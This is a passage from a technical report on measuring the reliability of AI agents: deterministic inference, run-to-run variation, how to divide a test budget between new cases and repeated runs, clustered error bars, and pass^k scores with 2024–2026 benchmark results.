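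The two leading open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this as an option. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as beta and listed the models on which it had been tested. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* shows that it is off by default. Both programs also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so a run at a temperature above zero can be repeated too.

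The guarantee doesn't always hold. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch and the way the server processed the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, all four had mismatches, even when only the batch changed. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change a word, but it means the company can't rely on getting the same text.

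Making a model's output deterministic now slows it down less than it used to, at least in research systems. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *LLM-42* that the slowdown affects every request on the server. When one of 11 simultaneous requests had to be deterministic, total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at normal speed, then rechecks only the requests that must be deterministic and regenerates their text from the first mismatch.

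Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps most of the fast calculations and fixes only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal software, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. But Detent has to be tuned to the expected traffic. It took up to four times as long with settings meant for a different kind of traffic as it did with the right ones.

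All these options are for companies that run a model on their own servers. A company that rents access to a vendor's model depends on what the vendor provides.

### Variation from outside the model

Even a model that repeats its calculations exactly will produce different output if its input changes. An agent receives new input at every step, and much of it can differ between runs.

In many tests of customer-service agents, a second language model plays the customer. Its output also varies because of random sampling and rounding errors, so it may mention the order number in its first message in one run and only when asked in the next. If the agent passes the first run and fails the second, the testers can't tell from the results alone whether the agent or the simulated customer caused the difference.

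The agent's tools may also respond differently from run to run. A website may change its layout, and a search engine may rank another page first. A slow database may time out, forcing the agent to try again or continue without the information. If each of ten calls to the company's systems has a 0.5% chance of timing out, 4.9% of runs will include at least one timeout. An agent that handled timeouts badly could miss a 1% failure-rate target for this reason alone.

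The date can also change the result. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days, the same request may qualify for one on Monday but not on Tuesday. If a test case uses the real date and its answer key still expects a refund, the grader marks a correct refusal as a failure.

When several agents work at once, they can interfere with one another. Two refund agents may look up the same order, see that nobody has paid a refund, and both pay it. Each agent would have passed alone, so testers who run cases one at a time never see this failure.

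The model or the service that supplies it may also change. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored a setting for how much effort Claude 4.6 and newer models put into a task. It then began passing the setting on, so an agent that had been sending it all along could start to behave differently even though its developers had changed nothing. OpenRouter announced this change, but vendors can also make changes without telling anyone, which is one reason to repeat the tests regularly.

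Outside causes often affect many runs together. If a payment system the agent uses is down for an hour, every run in that hour may fail. Testers who finish all their runs on a quiet afternoon learn nothing about busy days. The binomial model assumes that runs are independent, and shared causes like these violate that assumption. Spreading the runs over several days and times makes the sample more representative, though runs from the same hour can still fail together.

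Testers can remove most of this variation by resetting the database before each run, fixing the date and replaying saved copies of web pages. This helps them tell whether a failure comes from the agent or its surroundings. But customers will use the agent while databases are slow and websites are changing, so the runs used to estimate the failure rate p have to include those conditions.

### How a small difference grows

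The model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so one different token changes the scores for all later tokens. Gond and colleagues ran requests to a small model one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

A longer run has more chances to diverge from another run of the same task. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of changing because of rounding, the chance that at least one of n tokens changes is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

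| Tokens in the run | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Real changes aren't spread this evenly, because they happen where two tokens are almost equally likely. Many are also harmless. In Xin and colleagues' test, the answer usually stayed the same when the wording changed.

A change in wording can affect an agent's result in more ways, because the agent acts on what it writes. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by one agent, at temperature 0, to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory,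 studied more of the code and solved the task.

The first run had found the right file and could still have made the correct change, so it is hard to be sure that the different wording caused the failure. But that run's search returned less of the surrounding code, and everything the agent did afterwards depended on what it had seen.

### The 60,000-run study

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much all this affects an agent's score on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by automated tests. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and at two temperatures, the model's recommended setting and 0. Each of the 12 set-ups attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs averaging 31 tool calls each.

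The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation of the ten scores in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
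| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within each set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who runs a benchmark once and reports an improvement of two or three points may have had a lucky run.

Standard deviations at temperature 0 were above 1.5 points in only three of the six set-ups, and were 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 in the others, although the paper's summary says they exceeded 1.5 even at that temperature. Scores were less steady at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature in four set-ups, and no steadier in the other two. A standard deviation estimated from ten scores can easily be off by a quarter, so these results are weak evidence that temperature 0 makes agents more erratic, but better evidence that it doesn't make their scores much steadier.

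Runs stayed identical for longer at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, but still diverged early. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the typical pair of runs first differed at token 56 at temperature 0 and at token 5 at temperature 1, both within the first 1% of a run.

An agent's overall score can stay fairly steady while its results on individual tasks change a lot from run to run. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of R2E-Gym tasks in an average attempt, but about 60% at least once in five attempts. It therefore often failed about a quarter of the tasks even though it could solve them.

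The study doesn't separate the effects of rounding from those of changes in the agents' surroundings, so it can't show how much batch-invariant software would have helped. The models it used date from 2025 and are far weaker than today's best. But stronger agents still vary from run to run, as the leading system did in Banerjee and colleagues' customer-service tests.

### Whether determinism is worth buying

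Determinism is most valuable when someone has to explain a particular run. If the refund agent pays $10,000 by mistake, a developer who can repeat the run exactly can change one instruction at a time and see which change prevents the error. An auditor can repeat the run to confirm that the recorded model and inputs produced the decision. Both need batch-invariant software, and the company must have saved the model version, the seed and everything the agent's tools returned.

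Determinism helps customers much less, because it guarantees the same result only for identical inputs, and two customers in the same situation will rarely write the same message. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which models' performance changed substantially when the spacing, punctuation or capital letters changed but the meaning did not. A deterministic agent could consistently approve a refund request but refuse the same request with an added comma.

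Determinism also doesn't make the agent more accurate. In Xin and colleagues' tests, SGLang's deterministic mode solved 93.6% of the mathematics problems, about the same as the normal mode. If an agent decides a certain request correctly in 90% of runs, making it deterministic locks in one outcome, so it will be either always right or always wrong on that exact request. Over many such requests, it would still fail on about 10%, but it would fail on the same ones every time, like the blind-spot agent.

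Repeated runs of a deterministic agent can mislead testers. If the agent passes the same case five times in a frozen environment, "five out of five" looks like evidence of consistency, but the last four runs add no information. The company also can't benefit from retries, because the agent would repeat its first failure every time. In contrast, DeepSWE-preview, run at temperature 1 on R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt but 52.9% at least once in five attempts.

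Seeds avoid most of this conflict. Testers can give each run a different seed, which lets the results vary, and save the seeds so that they can repeat any run that fails. However, Xin and colleagues found that the results of seeded runs in SGLang's deterministic mode changed whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method, such as greedy decoding.

For a company that runs its own model, it would be reasonable to accept a slowdown of 4% to 17% to be able to replay disputed refunds. A slowdown of 67% or more is easier to justify on a separate test server, where developers can repeat failed runs without delaying customers. Making the agent deterministic doesn't lower its failure rate in either case. Even a deterministic agent may give similar customers different decisions, so the company still has to test different wordings of the same request.

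## Dividing a test budget between new cases and repeated runs

Each new wording of a request is a new test case, and someone has to write it and decide the right answer. Running an old case again takes less work. If the refund company has a budget of 1,000 runs, it could test 1,000 cases once each or 100 cases ten times each. Under the second plan, the ten runs on a case share whatever makes that case easy or hard, so they don't count as ten independent tests. If the agent always mishandles gift cards, all ten runs on one gift-card request will fail because of the same problem.

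### What repetition can reduce

Suppose the testers draw M cases at random and run each one N times. The agent fails case i with probability pᵢ. A single run on that case has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of N independent runs has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. The cases also differ from one another. Let B be the variance of pᵢ between cases and W the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The two sources of variation add up, so the average result on a randomly drawn case has variance B + W/N. Averaging over M independent cases divides this by M:

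variance of the observed failure rate = (B + W/N) / M

More runs per case shrink only the W term. Even with unlimited repetition, a variance of B/M remains, and only more cases can reduce it.

The sum B + W equals p(1 − p), the variance of one run on a random case. The intraclass correlation r is the share of this that comes from differences between cases, B/(B + W). Substituting r into the formula shows how many independent tests would give the same variance:

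effective sample size = MN / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With 100 cases, ten runs each and r = 0.5, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 182 independent tests. Unlimited runs on the same cases would raise that to only 200.

| How 1,000 runs are divided | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 cases, 2 runs each | 1,000 | 769 | 667 | 571 | 500 |
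| 200 cases, 5 runs each | 1,000 | 455 | 333 | 250 | 200 |
| 100 cases, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 270 | 182 | 129 | 100 |

Measured values of r are usually well above zero. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) mostly ran each question 64 times. They found values of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that need reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a set of questions whose answers must be pieced together from several documents. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a median of 0.74 for language models on programming problems.

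### Two agents that fail 2% of the time

Suppose the erratic agent and the blind-spot agent each fail 2% of the time on average instead of 10%, and testers run each one ten times on 100 cases.

| | Every case fails 2% of the time | 2% of cases always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 100 |
| Standard error of the failure rate | 0.44 points | 1.4 points |
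| Chance of 1,000 clean runs | about 2 in a billion | 13% |

Suppose all 1,000 runs succeed. If the company treats them as independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, below its 1% target. But the runs cover only 100 cases, so the 95% upper bound on the share of cases that always fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. An agent that always fails on 1% of requests would still pass all 1,000 runs 37% of the time.

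The 2.95% is also the lowest upper bound that the record supports for the overall failure rate p. A case passes all its runs with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, and for a given p, the average of this over cases is highest when each case either always fails or never does. So the 299 clean tests that a 1% target requires must cover 299 different cases, unless the company assumes something about how failures are spread across cases.

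Repeated runs do help find cases that fail some of the time. After one clean run on each of 100 cases, up to 30% of cases could still have a failure rate of 10% or more. After ten clean runs on each, that upper limit falls to 4.5%.

### This set of cases or future cases

Whether differences between cases count as uncertainty depends on what the company wants to know. If an agent produces the same 40 reports every month, the testers can run all 40 and estimate its average failure rate on exactly those tasks. The variance of that estimate is only W/(MN), so doubling the runs per report halves it. The refund agent will meet requests that nobody has tested, so the variance of its estimated failure rate must also include B/M.

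Economists use a similar rule. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that when researchers sample groups and then individuals within them, adjusting standard errors for grouping is justified because the population contains groups that the sample missed. They add that the data alone cannot show whether to adjust.

Pooling all the runs gives the wrong interval both for new problems and for the fixed set tested. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two sets of instructions. For GPT-4.1, which solved 59.6%, the pooled interval was 8.6 percentage points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for those 99. Across models, the pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide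 as necessary for the fixed set. In simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the success rate on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

When the intervals accounted for how scores would vary on new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart. Unlimited repeated runs would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%, because about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. The models gave single answers at a low temperature, so agents that take many steps may benefit more from repeated runs.

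Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites this finding and develops intervals for the fixed set. In the paper's extreme example, a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the others. Its score of 50% has no sampling error, but a method that treats the problems as random draws would give a wide interval.

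Ye's intervals can also be computed for quantities such as the share of problems a model solves at least half the time, and their coverage is guaranteed for any number of problems and runs. The usual bootstrap covered the true value too rarely in 41 of 135 simulated settings. But when extended to new problems, Ye's intervals were about twice as wide as those from an existing large-sample method. If a model never solves some of the problems, the results give a useful lower limit on the share it has any chance of solving, but no realistic number of runs gives a useful upper limit.

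Even for a fixed set of tasks, testers need some repeated runs to show that an estimate is precise. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but testers can't know that they agree without repeating some. They therefore run every task once and a random 220 a second time, and use the number of disagreements to set the width of the interval for the score. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 of the planned runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The interval is for the score on the 4,400 planned runs and doesn't include uncertainty about new tasks.

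### Runs, cases and scenarios

Tasks often belong to larger groups, and the same calculation applies at each level. Milletarì and Kundu, at Microsoft, average the runs within each task, then the tasks within each business scenario, then the scenarios. In their simulation with 20 tasks, the pooled standard error kept falling as they raised the number of runs per task to 100, while the correct standard error leveled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

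They also analyzed results from Thinkingbox, a benchmark with five business scenarios of about 100 tasks each. The results compare a Qwen model before and after further training.

| Scenario | Success before | Success after | Gain and its standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 ± 1.1 |
| Auto insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 ± 1.1 |
| Consulting services | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 ± 1.1 |
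| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 ± 0.8 |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 ± 1.2 |

The averages hide many changes in the other direction. In banking support, 69 tasks improved, but 28 got worse.

Milletarì and Kundu report standard errors for the gains that are about what run-to-run noise alone would produce with 20 runs per task, so they suit only claims about these particular tasks. A claim about new banking tasks needs a wider margin of error because the gain varied from task to task, and a claim about other kinds of business needs a still wider one. The average gain is 9.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 from run-to-run noise. Treating the five scenarios as a random sample of businesses raises the standard error to 1.7, and with so few scenarios the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 14 points.

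### Clustered standard errors

Testers do not need to know B and W to get a correct standard error for new cases. If every case has the same number of runs, they can calculate the failure rate for each case, take the standard deviation of those M numbers, and divide it by √M. The general version, which Miller recommends for related questions, is the clustered standard error:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over cases ( Σ over runs (result − overall average) )² )

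Here n is the total number of runs. When the runs on a case agree, their deviations from the average add up before the squaring and make the standard error larger, whereas the deviations of independent runs tend to cancel.

Mustahsan and colleagues derive the two-part variance and warn against pooling individual runs, but in the same paper they give the pooled formula for their confidence intervals, with the number of runs in the denominator.

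Separate cases can also form a cluster. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same math problems in many languages. If the refund company writes ten wordings of one request, the runs of all ten belong to a single cluster.

An interval based on this formula, like the Wald interval, has zero width when no run fails. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of coding agents with five runs on each of 25 proposed code changes, notes the same problem with intervals computed by resampling whole changes.

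For rare failures, a safer method is to count the cases with at least one failure and compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound, using the number of cases as the sample size. If 1 of 100 cases had any failures, the bound is 4.7%. This is also a valid upper bound on the average failure rate per run, because a case's chance of failing at least once in N runs can't be lower than its chance of failing in one.

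### The beta-binomial model

A more ambitious approach is to model how failure rates vary between cases. The beta-binomial model assumes that each pᵢ comes from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that runs on a case are then independent. The probability of x failures in N runs on one case is

P(x) = C(N, x) · B(a + x, b + N − x) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The average failure rate is a/(a + b), and r is 1/(a + b + 1). When a and b are both below 1, the distribution piles up near 0% and 100%, so most cases almost always pass or almost always fail. Zhou and colleagues found this shape for all 16 models.

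Published summaries can be enough to estimate r with this model. The leading system in Banerjee and colleagues' customer-service tests passed 85.5% of runs and passed 78.2% of tasks in all three rounds. Fitting a beta-binomial distribution to those figures gives an r of about 0.63, so the 1,665 runs on 555 tasks are equivalent to about 740 independent tests.

It can also tighten the bound when no run has failed, but only if we assume a value of r. For 1,000 failure-free runs on 100 cases, the 95% upper bounds are as follows.

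| Assumption | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All cases equally likely to fail (r = 0) | 0.30% |
| Beta-binomial, r = 0.5 | 1.02% |
| Beta-binomial, r = 0.75 | 1.65% |
| None | 2.95% |

A record without failures gives no information about whether failures recur, so the data cannot show which of these rows applies. The second row also shows a limit of the effective sample size. The formula gives 182, but about 290 independent tests without a failure would be needed to give the row's bound of 1.02%. The two numbers differ because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a perfect record.

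Even when the data include many failures, the model's predictions need checking. Zhou and colleagues fitted it to half of their problems and predicted the share of the other half that would pass all five runs. The predictions were off by 7.9 points on average, slightly worse than the 7.7 points from assuming that both halves had the same share.

### Choosing the numbers from a pilot

If new cases cost no more than repeated runs, one run per case gives the most precise estimate for new cases. Usually they cost more. Let each new case cost C to write and check, and each run cost c. The most precise division of a fixed budget is then

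N = √( (W/B) · (C/c) )

Medical researchers use the same formula to choose between recruiting more patients and taking more measurements from each. A'Hern (2021), in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, calculates that when r is 0.35, taking a second measurement from each patient improves precision as much as recruiting 48% more patients.

The company can estimate W and B from a pilot. Suppose it runs 100 cases three times each. Ninety never fail, four fail once, two fail twice and four fail every time. The average failure rate is 6.7%.

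1. For each case, multiply the observed failure rate by one minus itself, and then by N/(N − 1), here 3/2, because a few runs understate the variation. The average over all cases is W = 0.020.
2. Calculate the variance of the 100 observed failure rates, which is 0.049. Part of this is run-to-run noise, so subtract W/3. This leaves B = 0.043, and r is 0.68.
3. Put the costs into the formula. If a case costs $50 and a run $2, N is 3.4, so three runs per case is a sensible choice.
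4. Divide the budget by the cost of a case with all its runs. With $14,000, the company can afford 250 cases at $56 each.

| Runs per case | Cases for $14,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | 1.53 points |
| 3 | 250 | 1.41 points |
| 10 | 200 | 1.50 points |
| 50 | 93 | 2.15 points |

Three runs per case improve on one by only 8%, and any number from two to five works almost as well as three. This leeway helps because a pilot gives only a rough estimate of r. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per case in a pilot, mainly to estimate how much of the variation repetition could remove, but they found large errors in that estimate in their own tests.

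A pilot of an agent that fails 1% of the time may contain only two or three failures, so testers can learn more about r by rerunning the cases that failed. The chance that a failed case fails again is p + r(1 − p), which is close to r when failures are rare. If seven of ten failed cases fail again, r is roughly 0.7. The original failures still count in the results, even if the reruns pass.

This calculation is for estimating a failure rate. For a zero-failure approval test, the company should run each case once, because repeats can't reduce the 299 cases needed, and they make a good agent more likely to be rejected.

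### Comparing two versions

Repeated runs are more valuable when testers compare two versions of an agent on the same cases. The same cases are usually hard for both versions, so much of the variation between cases cancels out in the difference between their scores, and run-to-run noise makes up most of the rest. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern on most of the tests examined.

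HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them and testers compare only the overall scores, the scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the result to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The number of cases needed varies a lot between tests. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed comparisons between agents using only part of each benchmark. Deciding which agent was ahead took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld but 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Repeated runs cannot make up for too few informative cases. The main test in *Fixed or Deleted?* first averages the runs on each code change, so if two agents differ on only four changes, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, however many times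 each agent runs.

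## Success on every one of k attempts (pass^k)

Repeated runs add little to an estimate of the average failure rate, but they are the only way to tell whether an agent gets the same case right every time. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this with pass^k, the probability that all k independent runs of a case succeed, averaged over cases.

Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one does. Researchers were already using pass@k to evaluate programs written by language models. A programmer can generate ten versions of a program, run the tests and keep a version that passes, so one success is enough. But a refund agent that pays the wrong customer can't undo the mistake by trying again. The two measures are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

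### Estimating it from a limited number of runs

Suppose the agent succeeds in s of N runs on a case. Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures for that case as follows, then average over cases.

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(N, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N runs, and C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the s successful runs. The first ratio is therefore the probability that k runs picked at random from the N all succeeded. With seven successes in eight runs and k = 4, 35 of the 70 possible choices exclude the failed run, so the estimate is 0.50.

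A simpler calculation raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives (7/8)⁴, or 0.59. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same success can count more than once. The result is too high on average. Suppose an agent gets a case right half the time, so its true pass^2 is 0.25, and testers run the case twice. They see two successes a quarter of the time and one success half the time, so the squared success rate averages ¼ × 1² + ½ × (½)², or 0.375. The formula with combinations gives 1 after two successes and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true value of 0.25.

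The bias is worst when k is close to N. If an agent gets a case right 90% of the time and testers run it eight times, the simple calculation estimates pass^8 at 0.58 on average, but the true value is 0.43.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper that introduced the Thinkingbox benchmark, uses the simple calculation anyway, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. After 19 successes in 20 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is 0% and the simple one is 36%. Zero looks too low for a single task, but the errors cancel when the estimates are averaged over many tasks. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on each run of every task, its true pass^20 is 36%. With 20 runs per task, the unbiased estimates average 36% and the simple ones average 52%. The unbiased formula is therefore better for a benchmark score, which is an average over tasks.

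### What the curve shows about failures

An agent's average success rate doesn't determine its pass^k. The three agents below all succeed 90% of the time on average. The mixed agent always succeeds on 80% of cases and succeeds half the time on the other 20%.

| | Average | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic: succeeds 90% of the time on every case | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | over 99.9% |
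| Mixed | 90% | 85% | 81% | 80% | 99.9% |
| Blind spot: always succeeds on 90% of cases | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The erratic agent's pass^8 equals its average success rate raised to the eighth power. Any other agent with the same average has a higher pass^8.

If pass^k falls steadily as k grows, the failures are spread over most cases. If it stays flat, the same cases fail every time. A curve that drops and then levels off, like the mixed agent's, points to a limited group of unreliable cases, and the level it reaches is the share of cases the agent always gets right. The drop from k = 1 to k = 2 equals the variance due to chance within cases, so two runs per case are enough to estimate it. If pass@k levels off below 100%, either the agent never solves the remaining cases or their answer keys are wrong.

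*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) gives both curves for models playing Chinese chess. In the easier of two settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of attempts, with a pass^2 of 11.2% and a pass^3 of 5.9%. If all cases had been equally hard, pass^2 and pass^3 would have been 4.9% and 1.1%. After one success on a case, the model had about a 51% chance of succeeding again (11.2/22.1). Its successes were therefore concentrated on certain cases, but it was unreliable even on those.

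The two curves can also show how a change affected an agent. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after training that raised its average success rate by nine points. Its pass@5 and pass@20 hardly changed, while its pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

### Results from 2024 to the newest models

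In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while using a company's databases. A run passes only if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer all the required information. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was under 25%. That is far above the 2% it would have scored if every task had been equally hard, so it must have handled some tasks much more reliably than others.

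Newer models do better on harder tests, but they still often fail tasks that they solve on other attempts. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models three attempts at each of 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting system. Each attempt started from a fresh copy of the database, and the agent had to make exactly the right changes to it, between three and 221 per task. Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of tasks at least once, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts, and solved 58.8% of tasks all three times (pass^3). For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.0%, 72.0% and 57.6%. Some models ranked differently on average success rate than on pass^3. Opus 4.8 had a higher average than Grok 4.5 (68.8% against 66.1%) but a lower pass^3 (50.8% against 52.3%).

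*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in November and December 2026 on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three effort settings, in up to five scaffolds. These are the results for the five models with the highest averages.

| Model | Average success | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
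|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 23.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.2% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and on about a quarter of tasks it passed some attempts and failed others. Part of this inconsistency may come from the grader, which was a language model for 90 of the 100 tasks.

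Pass@k and pass^k can rank the same agents in different orders. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for nine. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 36. Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%, so a single attempt at a randomly chosen task is slightly more likely to succeed with Opus 5.5. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* nevertheless recommends GPT-6 Astra to users with only one attempt. GPT-6 Astra's consistency helps a user who knows in advance which tasks it gets right.

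### Longer tasks and failing tools

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) studied how reliability changes as tasks get longer. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with three attempts per task in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. In the standard scaffold, the average success rate on one attempt fell as follows.

| Time a person would need | Average success on one attempt |
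|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| More than 2 hours | 52.1% |

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. A score that gives credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length, so an agent has fewer chances to make a mistake on the document task.

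Khanal and colleagues define their reliability curve in terms of pass^k, but their result tables give success rates on single attempts. The tables therefore show that agents fail more on longer tasks, but not whether they become less consistent. They also say that success falls faster than it would if each step had the same independent chance of failing. Under that assumption, the success rate on tasks four times as long would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than this formula predicts, though Qwen3 30B did worse on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours (22% against a predicted 33%).

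Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Khanal and colleagues report GPT-4o's pass@8 on τ-bench as 25%, but that figure is its pass^8. Its pass@8 can't be lower than its success rate on single attempts, which is 61%.

Unreliable tools can also make an agent less consistent. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) tested three models on 161 office and service tasks while making some tool calls fail or stall. When 60% of calls had a fault, Claude Opus 4.6's pass^3 fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, but its pass@3 fell only from about 81% to 77%. Across the models, pass^3 dropped by up to 24 points.

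Some of this contrast comes from how the two metrics are calculated. If an agent's success rate on a case falls from 90% to 80%, its pass^3 falls from 73% to 51%, but its pass@3 falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%. Still, the experiment shows that a team relying on pass@3 could overlook a serious problem with its tools.

### Choosing k

Benchmarks use different values of k, so their scores aren't comparable. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every case has a pass^8 of 92% and a pass^100 of 37%, and a vendor could advertise either. A choice of k is easier to defend when it matches how the agent is used. If an agent prepares the same report every weekday, pass^5 is the chance of a week without a mistake, provided the runs are independent.

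Testers can't estimate pass^k without further assumptions if k is larger than the number of runs per case. For example, GPT-6 Astra's ShellBench results fit an agent that always succeeds on 42.5% of tasks, succeeds 56.2% of the time on another 35.6%, and never succeeds on the rest. They also fit an agent that succeeds 91.6% of the time on 63.4% of tasks and 12.1% of the time on the others. Both agents would match GPT-6 Astra's average success rate, pass@3 and pass^3, but the first would have a pass^8 of 43% and the second 31%.

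*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives a formula for pass^k at any k, assuming that success rates vary between tasks according to a mixture of beta distributions. A single beta distribution that matches GPT-6 Astra's average success rate and pass^3 predicts a pass^8 of 39%. This prediction is plausible, but three attempts per task are too few to confirm it.

### Error bars

A pass^k score needs its own margin of error. When k equals the number of runs, each case either passes every run or doesn't, so testers can use the Wilson interval with the number of cases as the sample size. Kimi-K3 solved 190 of the 323 E-Bench tasks all three times, which gives an interval of 53% to 64% for its pass^3 rate on similar tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 186, so the results don't show which model is more reliable. The differences between the leading models on ShellBench's 100 tasks are also too small to rank them.

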